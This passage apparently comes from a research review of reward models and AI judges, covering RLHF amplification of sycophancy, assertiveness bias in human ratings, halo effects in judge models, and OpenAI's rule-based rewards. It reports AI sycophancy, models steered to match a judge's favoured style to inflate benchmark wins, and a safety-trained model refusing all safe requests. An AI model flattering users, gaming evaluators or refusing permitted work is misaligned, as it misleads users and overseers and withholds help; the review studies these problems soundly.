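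They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and on a matching rubric that emphasised the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the value-emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. In all 20 pairs, the value-emphasising rubric produced more inappropriate agreement. The largest gap was 6.0 points, for supportiveness. The average gap was 1.7 points at step 500 and was still growing when training stopped.

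Three points is a small difference for rubrics this blunt, especially since the opposite rubrics explicitly reward correction. The researchers also chose the values because they expected an effect. With 20 values drawn at random, some rubrics made sycophancy more common and others less. The experiment shows that a rubric for a harmless-sounding value can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice. It also suggests that readers can learn very little from a label like "supportive: 0.2" in a table of weights without seeing the question behind it.

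The study's third experiment involved no weights or training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 older models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and the prompts were designed to elicit such agreement, so the effect may be smaller with real users. Developers would still have to address this effect even if they removed all reward for agreement.

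### How optimisation amplifies a small tilt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward increases agreement with false beliefs. They assume an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of every response by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes. If a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p before training, the probability afterwards is

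p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over the others. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For gentle training, this just means that agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

For a weighted sum, the formula implies that if agreement adds w to the reward and the responses are otherwise alike, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βw). The table starts from a model that agrees half the time.

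| Net weight on agreement | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 56% | 77% | 92% |
| 0.04 | 51% | 55% | 60% |

At β = 1, the trained model agrees about as often as the raters chose agreement. At higher values of β, the same six-point tilt produces near-constant agreement. The second row uses the net advantage from the example with imperfect labels. Although those raters chose the correction 60% of the time, a model trained on their fitted weights at β = 10 would agree with the false belief 60% of the time. The increase is smaller for a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs before training. If it starts at 1%, a weight of 0.24 at β = 5 raises the rate only to about 3%.

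Best-of-n favors agreement less strongly when drafts differ in many other ways. Suppose half the drafts agree with the user, and the scores vary about as much as the 2023 regression's 71.3% accuracy implies. With a weight of 0.24, the selected draft would then agree with the user a little over 60% of the time when chosen from 16 drafts and just under 70% when chosen from 256.

Under heavy optimisation, the average reward can be a poor guide to how the model's behaviour will change, because e^(βr) gives far more weight to the few highest-scoring responses. A few corrections with very high rewards can reverse the drift towards agreement, even if agreement has the higher reward on average. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and others fall, though details of the training could also explain it.

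The theory also shows that a single weight can favor agreement when a more flexible reward would penalize it on average. Suppose agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreement is outrageous. Agreement wins 54% overall, so a regression with one question about agreement gives it a positive weight, about 0.16. A reward model that can score each response separately gives the outrageous responses such a low reward that agreement averages about 0.1 lower than correction. Gentle training on that reward would reduce sycophancy, while training on the single weight would increase it.

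To see how common such tilts are, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of several thousand prompts in which the user doubted a right answer or suggested a wrong one. Small public reward models gave corrections the higher average reward on most prompts, but gave agreement the higher average on roughly 30% to 40%. As the number of drafts grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The model received different instructions for the agreeing and correcting responses, so part of the tilt may come from rewarding an encouraging style.

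They conjecture that the tilt toward agreement is worse when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will see the agreeing response as correct. Chatbot Arena collects judgments this way, and its large gap on invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But its overall preference for agreement is no stronger than HH-RLHF's once ties are excluded, so the evidence is weak.

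They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty gives the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all trained models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original did. In the simple case above, the penalty equals the net weight on agreement. To apply it, the developer needs a judge that can tell which beliefs are false and one that can recognise agreement even when it is only implied.

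## Error checklists and overall ratings: when the atomic judgments are biased too

The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose works only if somebody can tell which beliefs are false. Every other method so far also relies on atomic judgments, which people can get wrong too. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected atomic judgments and overall ratings of the same responses and tested both for bias.

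The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models, all now long out of date, wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the source data sets. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error as present or absent in each response. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. There were 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

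### Which errors lowered the ratings

The researchers predicted the overall ratings from the checklist answers with a Lasso regression, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets weak ones to exactly zero. Each weight estimates how many points an error takes off the overall rating. Six of the ten error types received nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt had much smaller ones. Leaving out one error type at a time barely changed the other weights.

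The four errors with zero weight, which included harmful content, may still have mattered to raters. Hosking and colleagues point out that these were also the rarest errors, and put their rate below 1%. The Lasso penalty shrinks the estimated effects of rare errors more than those of common ones. If an error occurs in a share p of responses and is unrelated to the other errors, the penalty reduces its estimated effect by about α / (p(1 − p)) points, and an effect smaller than that gets no weight. The study set α to 0.01. The table applies the formula, in its usual software convention, to error rates averaged over the five sources of responses.

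| Error | Share of responses | Drop in rating needed for any weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 0.3% | 3.6 points |
| Exceeding a chatbot's scope | 0.7% | 1.5 points |
| Poor fluency | 1.1% | 0.9 points |
| Refusal | 1.9% | 0.5 points |
| Factual error | 6.0% | 0.2 points |

The average rating was about 3.65, so a response could fall at most 2.65 points below it. Harmful content would therefore have received zero weight even if every rater had given every harmful response the lowest possible score. Only two or three of the 900 responses were harmful, too few for any method to estimate a weight. A developer who needs that weight has to set it by hand or deliberately collect more harmful responses.

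Factual errors were the most common type, so rarity doesn't explain their low weight. The penalty also shrank the weight on refusal more than the weight on factual errors, so the gap would probably have been wider without it. More likely, raters often didn't notice factual errors. Anyone can see a refusal, but finding a factual error takes research, which only the checklist group had instructions to do. Even that group agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and errors in the scores shrink a weight, as in the constructed example. The low weight is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind being misinformed.

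The checklist group also gave overall ratings after marking the errors, and these ratings correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's did. Perhaps the checklist drew people's attention to errors they would have overlooked, or they wanted their ratings to match the errors they had marked. Either way, a developer who collects both answers from the same people will get larger weights than one who asks separate groups.

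### Judging facts in a response to the wrong prompt

As an attention check, some pairs included a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response should score low on relevance, but it is no more likely to contain false statements or contradict itself. Under the instructions, annotators were supposed to pass a correct but irrelevant response on factuality and contradiction, but they still marked the mismatched responses down on both.

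Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which annotators quickly decide that a response is bad and then expect it to contain errors. Some annotators may instead have misunderstood the question. A summary of the wrong article says things that are false of the right one, and someone could reasonably call that a factual error. The mismatch did not affect marks for repetition, refusal or formatting, which suggests that an overall impression has less influence on judgments that are easy to check.

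### Assertive errors

The second experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the tone of the responses, using hidden instructions that made models write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 responses and 7,200 annotations. They also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

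| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. In the assertive responses, crowdworkers caught at most about one factual error in eleven. Complexity had no such effect on their factual judgments.

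The researchers checked only about 60 responses per row, so the rise in the factual error rate they themselves found could be chance. The gap between the two groups widens by 17 points from the cautious to the assertive responses, a little over two standard errors, so that change is less likely to be chance. The researchers also knew what they expected to find, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

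A third group rated how assertive each response was, and these ratings correlated 0.68 with overall quality. The correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher quality ratings, because better responses may also sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which probably lowered both ratings.

### Why changing the weights does not help

The crowdworkers resemble Ben from the constructed example, who wants accuracy but overestimates it in fluent answers. Ben's mistake affected his choice between responses, while theirs affects the atomic judgment itself, and so affects the score however the developer sets the weights.

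Suppose a committee sets the weights by hand and gives assertiveness no weight. Each response scores 1 for accuracy if crowdworkers find no factual error, and 0 otherwise. Assertive responses then average 0.978 and cautious ones 0.929, so assertive responses lead by 0.049 times the weight on accuracy. According to the researchers' checks, cautious responses should lead by 0.121 times that weight. Increasing the weight on accuracy therefore makes the committee's score favour assertive responses more, even though they seem to be less accurate.

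Fitted weights have the same problem, and reading them won't reveal it, because the coefficient table would show a weight on accuracy that nobody wants to remove. If the table also had a weight on assertiveness, setting it to zero would leave the effect of assertiveness on the accuracy judgments. A developer could instead subtract points for an assertive tone, but would need independent fact-checks to know how many. The penalty would also lower the scores of correct and incorrect assertive answers equally, because no set of weights can recover an error that the annotators missed.

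Bias in the atomic judgments weakens the case for splitting an evaluator, but it isn't a reason to prefer holistic comparisons, because their raters can overlook the same errors. A developer should therefore check the atomic judgments before arguing about the weights.

### Do judge models keep criteria apart?

Untrained people often don't judge each criterion separately. Crowdworkers and experts rated the 1,600 machine-written news summaries in SummEval for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the crowdworkers rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished them more clearly. The experts had a research background in summarization and could correct their ratings in a second round.

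Haldar and colleagues asked two judge models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, about one criterion at a time and examined their internal activity. Each criterion had its own set of internal features that tracked the experts' ratings, so the models were not applying a single idea of quality to every criterion. Even so, their fluency scores agreed with the experts' worse than chance, at −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, where 0 is chance. This may be partly because the summaries were all in lower case and the fluency rubric penalised formatting problems.

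Sunkavalli measured the halo effect in judge models and trained essay raters as the correlation between sub-scores that remains after accounting for essay quality and severity. The median judge had a lower correlation than both human raters on two sets of essays (0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one, 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other). But an earlier comparison, which used different essays and rubrics for the judges and the humans, suggested that judges were as bad as people or worse. The human correlations also fall to between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model is fitted without the judges. Sunkavalli therefore considers it unresolved whether judges or humans show the stronger halo effect, which seems right.

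*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a larger contrast. Five people scored 73 responses by Gemini models for sycophancy and for refusal, and treated not refusing as nearly the same thing as flattering the user, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two. The AI judge's correlation on the same responses was 0.07. The raters were Keough, three relatives and another acquaintance, and the sample favoured responses on which the judge's repeated votes disagreed. Across all 8,830 responses the judge's correlation was 0.36, so the true contrast is probably smaller. The judge also gave all its scores in one call, so, as Keough notes, a halo effect can't be separated from faults that really do occur together.

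Regressing a judge's verdicts on its own criterion scores also does not show whether those scores are biased. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the part of the verdict that the scores can't explain as implicit bias, citing the regressions by Feuer and colleagues. But if a judge chose a verdict first and then scored every criterion to match, a halo effect, its scores would explain the verdict almost perfectly and it would look less biased by this measure.

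### Separate prompts for each criterion

When a judge scores all the criteria in one call, its answer on the first can influence its answers on the rest. Asking about each criterion in a separate call prevents this. In Sunkavalli's test, separate calls roughly halved the typical residual correlation, which fell for five of the six judges. This exploratory test was not part of the registered plan, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

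In a larger comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls did not reliably improve accuracy. Three judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, made about 5,000 judgments one criterion at a time and then again with the whole rubric in view. Of the 27 comparisons of accuracy against human labels, one for each judge on each of nine datasets, 16 showed no difference larger than 5 points and seven were inconclusive. In the other four, separate calls were better by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies, but worse by about 6 points for both on essays by language learners. The judges had marked those essays too harshly, and seeing the whole rubric made them somewhat more lenient, which probably explains part of the whole rubric's advantage there.

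These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo. They also measured accuracy against human labels, which may contain halo too. If human raters let an overall impression affect every criterion, a judge that does the same could match their labels better. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, a modest price for less correlated scores.

Adding more judges is a less promising remedy. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities for each answer without writing any text. On the wrong answers in which Jev was most confident, the three judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Averaging judges will not remove an error they share, though some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

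The newer studies give some reason to think that the blurring of criteria found in 2023 is less of a problem with current judge models, especially when each criterion has its own call. They provide much less evidence about assertiveness, because none of them varied a response's tone while holding its claims fixed. Separate calls may not reduce any bias from assertiveness, since a judge asked only about facts still reads the same assertive text.

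A developer can test for this bias with the kind of edit Chen and colleagues use, by writing the same claims once cautiously and once assertively and asking the judge to score each version's accuracy. If the assertive version scores higher, the developer needs a better way to score accuracy, such as extracting the claims and checking each against a source without showing the judge the original wording.

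## Weights fitted to comparisons made by AI judges

Developers also use judge models to make holistic comparisons, because a model can compare far more responses than people can for the same money. Weights fitted to those comparisons describe what the judge model favours, which may not be what people favour. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference by fitting the same kind of regression to the choices that people and 32 language models made on the same pairs of responses.

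### People and 32 models on the same pairs

The researchers sampled about 5,240 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, covering ten kinds of request, such as code and advice, plus a group of unsafe requests. The human choices were the votes of the site's visitors. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel any preference for the response shown first or second. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the responses for nearly all of 29 properties, including clarity, support for the user's stance and three severities of error.

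As in the 2023 regression on sycophancy, each difference is 1, 0 or −1, and a prior pulls the weights toward zero. The researchers fitted each group of requests separately, so most fits had 400 pairs for up to 29 weights. If a property differs in half the pairs, its weight has a standard error of at least 0.14 before the prior takes effect, or about 3.5 percentage points in a response's chance of winning. Small differences within one group are therefore unreliable. The fits reproduced 78.1% of people's choices. Among the AI judges, all now long out of date, they reproduced 86.8% of GPT-4-Turbo's choices and 63.2% of LLaMA-2-7B's, the lowest share for any model.

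In the 388 pairs where the user had expressed an opinion, people gave the largest weight to supporting it, while GPT-4-Turbo gave the largest weight to avoiding severe errors. In the 401 pairs where the user's request contained a mistake or bias, GPT-4-Turbo gave the largest weight to correcting it, which was not among people's top three properties. People also disliked responses that admitted a limit. This property was among their three lowest in nine of the eleven groups, and among GPT-4-Turbo's three lowest in two.

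Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-Turbo emphasizes correctness, clarity and harmlessness more than people do. The evidence on harmlessness is mixed, since it was among GPT-4-Turbo's three lowest properties in five groups. That may be because almost every response was harmless (the average score was 2.90 out of 3), and the prior leaves little weight on a property that rarely differs between responses. On unsafe requests, harmlessness was among people's three lowest properties.

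### Do people care less about errors?

The table gives the chance that a response with fewer errors wins if nothing else differs, averaged over the kinds of request.

| Severity of error | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |

For severe errors, these figures correspond to weights of about 0.53 for people and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo. But inconsistent choices make every fitted weight smaller, and people's choices were harder to predict, with an accuracy of 78% compared with 87% for GPT-4-Turbo. If the weighted differences are roughly normal, these accuracies imply that GPT-4-Turbo's differences are spread about twice as widely as people's. GPT-4-Turbo's greater consistency alone could then explain nearly all of the gap on severe errors, but not the gap on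 moderate ones, where its weight is more than three times as large.

The order of the weights is a fairer comparison, because general noise does not change it. Avoiding severe errors came first in eight of the eleven groups for GPT-4-Turbo and in four for people. On code, people's top three were novelty, rich information and length. So Li and colleagues seem right about the direction of the difference, but the percentages exaggerate it.

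People may also notice fewer errors without caring less about them. Suppose they weigh severe errors as GPT-4-Turbo does but notice only half the differences. They would pick the better response 76.2% of the time when they noticed a difference and 50% when they didn't, or 63.1% overall, which is almost exactly the observed figure.

### Which models resemble each other

Li and colleagues compared models by correlating their fitted weights. The average correlation was 0.83 among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters, 0.88 among those with more than 30 billion, and 0.74 between the two groups. Belonging to the same series, such as LLaMA-2 or Qwen, made no difference to the correlation on average. Fine-tuning a model to be a helpful assistant made its choices more decisive but mostly did not change the weights. People and GPT-4-Turbo differed most from the rest. All these fits used GPT-4-Turbo's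 labels, so errors in those labels may have made the models look more alike than they were.

More recently, Cao and colleagues measured the weights of 19 judges released in 2025 and 2026. Across pairs of judges, the weights had an average correlation of 0.61. If all 19 had shared one set of weights, sampling noise would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.94, so the differences are real. Every judge gave correctness a positive weight, in line with the 2024 result for GPT-4-Turbo. However, Gemma-4-31B gave its largest positive weight to following instructions, and Mistral-Small-24B gave its largest to formatting.

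### Writing to a judge's taste

Li and colleagues also tested whether a judge's weights can be used to help a model score well. They told models to show either the three properties that the judge weighted most for each kind of request or the three it weighted least. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer by GPT-4-Turbo on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark.

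| Model answering | Judge | No instruction | Top three | Bottom three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.0% | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 50.0% | 50.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.7% | 42.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 9.2% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

The study's main result is the 32-point gain in the first row, but the same model gained less than a point with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo's weaker reasoning. A preference for a style may also be easier to satisfy than a preference for correctness, since telling a model to avoid errors does not give it the knowledge to do so. When two of the researchers judged 80 of the requests, no model gained more than three wins. The sample is small but large enough to rule out a 32-point improvement.

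In a second test, the researchers labelled about 4,000 pairs with the fitted weights and trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, on those labels. Its win rate rose from 6.5% to 17.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, and from 3.1% to 4.1% when they used GPT-4-Turbo's weights and judgments instead. The gain with GPT-3.5-Turbo is good evidence that the weights predict that judge's preferences. It is also a reason for caution about using them as a reward, because they can train another model to match those preferences.

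### Support Vector Rubrics

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave one judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, an even larger role. The judge was shown about 36,600 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a public preference data set, and told which response had won each pair. For each pair, it proposed two to six criteria that the winner met better than the loser. Merging near-duplicates left about 1,000 criteria.

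The judge then applied criteria to the pairs. For each criterion i, it marked both responses as pass or fail and said which was better, which together give a difference zᵢ between −1.25 and 1.25. The total for a pair of responses to prompt x is

F = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ

where wᵢ is a weight that applies to all prompts and cannot be negative, and αᵢ(x) is the output of a small neural network that picks relevant criteria from the words of the prompt. The fit minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−F)), plus a penalty for selecting similar criteria together. Despite the name, which comes from support vector machines, the first part is the logistic model again, with weights that vary by prompt. A criterion's influence is the product of two fitted numbers, so a reader can't interpret wᵢ alone.

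The researchers repeated the fit three times. Between rounds, they found pairs that the total ranked wrongly or ranked correctly by only a narrow margin, and had GPT-OSS-120B write plausible but worse answers to those prompts. The judge then proposed new criteria for these hard cases, and the researchers removed criteria that were redundant or had little influence. The system uses six criteria from the bank to compare new responses.

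The table shows accuracy on RubricBench, which has 1,147 pairs chosen to mislead judges, and on three general benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B is the judge in every row.

| Method | RubricBench | General benchmarks, average | Safety part of RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 55.2% | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| Judge writes criteria for each prompt | 59.0% | 78.5% | 84.4% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% | 87.2% | 72.4% |
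| Human-written criteria | 83.1% | – | – |

The RubricBench result is excellent, and it held up when four other judges applied the same bank (77.4% to 82.4%). But on the general benchmarks, the method is barely better than asking the judge directly, and on safety it is 11 points worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the safety result to the data, which contain few pairs about refusals. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety. Of the 159 criteria for code, 118 are about format, and the bank has no criterion for whether a response did the task. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the system preferred a tidy list of suggestions to the rewritten text.

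Giving the six criteria equal weight lowered accuracy on RubricBench to 64.3%, which seems to contradict Dawes's finding that equal weights do well. But using only the top criterion, with no trade-offs, still gave 81.5%. The learned weights therefore seem to help mainly by giving one criterion enough weight that the others together can't override it. They are much weaker evidence about how to balance several important criteria.

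Although the method matched the accuracy of human-written criteria, the two disagreed about which response was better in 27% of the pairs. Each was right in about half of those.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that "the bank inherits whatever systematic biases the training judge carries". They say the preference data came from that judge, without human annotations, but this conflicts with their own account of the experiment. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes the HelpSteer3 preferences as human-annotated. The judge wrote and scored the criteria and supplied about 850 deliberately worse answers, but people seem to have chosen the winners in the original pairs, so the bank can inherit biases from both the judge and the people. One of its high-weight criteria rewards a follow-up question that encourages the user to keep talking. Another rewards a friendly, encouraging tone for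 frustrated users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics emphasising such values can slightly increase sycophancy.

### Are AI comparisons cleaner?

The best argument for AI comparisons is that they are more consistent than human ones. Given the spreads estimated above, one choice by GPT-4-Turbo gives as much information about the ratio between two weights as a little over two human choices. When Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights on separate halves of the data, the two sets agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99 across judges.

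But consistency removes only random noise, which didn't cause the errors in the weights. If a judge systematically prefers length or confidence, consistency makes the weight on that preference more precise. Two consistent judges can also give precise answers that disagree, as the correlation of 0.61 shows.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares people with four AI judges and finds that the judges favour responses with diverse citations more strongly than people do, even though the judges could not look up the cited sources. Two of the judges, Gemma and Qwen, also strongly favour longer responses.

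To test the judges' weights, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's atomic judgments but refitted the weights to outside labels in 17 data sets. The labels came from people, AI or benchmarks. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. For the four judges tested with only 256 labels per data set, agreement rose by 1.7 to 4.1 points. A developer could therefore let a model make the atomic judgments and collect a few hundred comparisons from people to set the weights, although this would bring back people's biases.

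A developer might still reasonably prefer GPT-4-Turbo's weights to those of Arena voters, because GPT-4-Turbo favored responses that corrected users' mistakes, while voters favored responses that supported their opinions. This choice is about which values to use, and it would be just as reasonable if the voters had been more consistent than GPT-4-Turbo.

### One model in both roles

The weights are harder to interpret when the same model scores the atomic judgments and makes the comparisons, as GPT-4-Turbo did in the 2024 study. If it missed an error when labelling a response, it probably also missed it when comparing responses, so its choices would match its labels better than people's choices did. This may explain part of its 86.8% accuracy. Because the labels came from GPT-4-Turbo, the weights fitted to people's choices measure their sensitivity to what it labelled as errors. Four of the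 researchers checked a sample and agreed with 160 of the 188 errors it had listed.

A judge can also adjust its atomic judgments to fit its verdict. Suppose a judge always picks the longer response and, when asked which response is more correct, names the one it picked 80% of the time. A regression that leaves out length would give correctness a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. That is larger than GPT-4-Turbo's weight on severe errors, even though correctness had no effect on this judge's choices. The regression measures only how closely the two answers are associated, not which one influenced the other.

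The same doubt applies to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), which reports that the overall scores judges gave to different models correlated perfectly with the models' style scores. Style may have determined the verdicts, or the verdicts may have influenced the style scores. But the regressions by Feuer and colleagues left a large share of the verdicts unexplained, so using one model for both the verdicts and the scores on qualities such as style does not guarantee a close fit.

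To see how much a judge's own atomic judgments matter, Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's choices twice, once with those judgments and once with the majority judgments of all 19 judges. The table gives the average weights after dividing each judge's weights by their average absolute value.

| Atomic judgment | Judge's own readings | Majority readings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |
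| Hallucination rate | −2.24 | −1.49 |
| Correct final answer | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Strategy quality | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 |

The weight on harmfulness falls by more than half when other judges help to decide what is harmful. This could happen if judges call a response harmful partly because they have already rejected it. But the weight would also fall if a judge sincerely disagreed with the majority about what is harmful, because the majority's readings would then be a poor measure of that judge's own assessment.

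Overall, the fits predicted the judges' choices about equally well from each judge's own readings (82.2%) and from the majority's (82.0%). This is somewhat reassuring, because judges that invented their atomic judgments to justify their verdicts should be much easier to predict from their own readings. But the majority readings have an advantage, since pooling 19 judges removes some noise. Gemma-4-31B's own readings predicted its choices 3.5 points better than the majority's did.

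A developer can easily repeat this test by having a second model score the atomic judgments and refitting the weights. Any weight that changes a lot needs a closer look before it goes into a reward. A weight that stays the same could still reflect an error that both models share, and shared errors were common among the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested.

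## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: fitted and hand-set weights compared

In every case so far, the analyst looked for weights that reproduced overall verdicts from people or judge models. OpenAI's rule-based rewards use the same kind of weighted sum, but the weights are fitted to a written policy on how an assistant should respond to unsafe requests (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). The policy determines which of two responses is better, and the fit finds weights that put them in that order. This step doesn't use anyone's overall impression, so the method should avoid much of the bias that fitting to overall verdicts brings back.

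According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4. The models in the published experiments are long out of date, but researchers still use the procedure. In 2026, Fan and colleagues fitted their weights with the same loss function.

### Two problems with human comparisons

In one experiment, Mu and colleagues had annotators rank responses to users talking about self-harm. Some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. The policy did not require this, but a reward model trained on the rankings could learn the same preference.

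The other problem came mainly from the mix of examples in the data. The researchers trained a model on ratings from annotators who knew the policy and had labelled similar prompts for months, and it refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators had not preferred refusals to good answers, but only a third of the safe prompts in the data came with a refusal as a bad example. The reward model's training data therefore contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same reward as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of its training comparisons.

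Every label in such a data set could be correct, but the comparisons contained too little information about when refusing is wrong, so this was a failure of identification more than a bias. The researchers repaired the data by replacing one response to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. In a later evaluation, the model trained on the repaired data still refused about 15% of safe requests. For example, it refused to give a user the best way to steal a base in baseball.

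Synthetic data can have the same gap, but a developer who generates the examples decides the mix and can correct it quickly.

### From a policy to a ranking

The policy sorts requests into three kinds. Requests for criminal advice, for example, call for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. Users who talk about harming themselves should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges how they feel and gently encourages them to seek help. The assistant should comply with everything else, including requests to classify or summarise text about harmful subjects.

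Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "uses judgmental language". A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response, and these probabilities are the atomic judgments. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the largest grader's accuracy averaged 93.6%, ranging from 82.9% on whether a response was complete and accurate to 99.6% on whether it was threatening.

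Rules then combine the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with stylistic flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. The weighted sum uses 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the assistant should answer. In each set, five features are class scores and the rest are single propositions.

To fit the weights, the researchers needed responses of known quality, so they had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these could be one perfect refusal, two refusals with random faults such as judgmental language, and one response with the forbidden content. Because the researchers had asked for these faults, they could rank the responses by how well each followed the policy, without anyone comparing them.

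### Fitting the weights

During training, a response c to a prompt p earns the total reward

R_total(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_N φ_N(p, c)

where φᵢ is the score on feature i and wᵢ is its weight. R_help comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests among them. It stays fixed while the procedure looks for the weights.

For every pair in which the policy ranks response a above response b, the procedure computes a hinge loss:

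loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a))

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, and it grows as the lead shrinks or reverses. The fit minimises the average loss over all such pairs.

Suppose a user asks for malware. Response A briefly refuses and response B supplies the code. The helpfulness model gives A 0.2 and B 1.5, because B does what the user asked. The grader gives A 0.98 and B 0.02 for stating an inability to comply, and A 0.01 and B 0.95 for containing disallowed content. The table shows the result when stating an inability to comply has a positive weight and containing disallowed content has a negative weight of the same size.

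| Size of both weights | Total for A | Total for B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 1.46 | 0.29 | 0 |

The loss reaches zero when both weights are about 1.21, and larger weights don't reduce it further. The size of the weights here reflects how much the rules must add to outweigh the helpfulness model's score, whereas in the logistic model it reflected how consistently raters chose. OpenAI says the aim is to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary, so that the helpfulness model can still influence things like writing style.

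Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of request are enough. With the largest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 0.3% to 1.5% of comparisons, depending on the kind of request.

### What still gets into the weights

Human preferences still enter the fit through the helpfulness model. Suppose an overcautious reward model scored the malware pair, giving the refusal 1.5 and the code 0.2. The refusal would already lead by 1.3, so the loss would be zero and the fit could leave both weights at zero instead of 1.21, even though the policy and the responses are the same as before. The weights are therefore what someone has to add to a particular reward model to make it follow the policy, not a measure of what the policy values.

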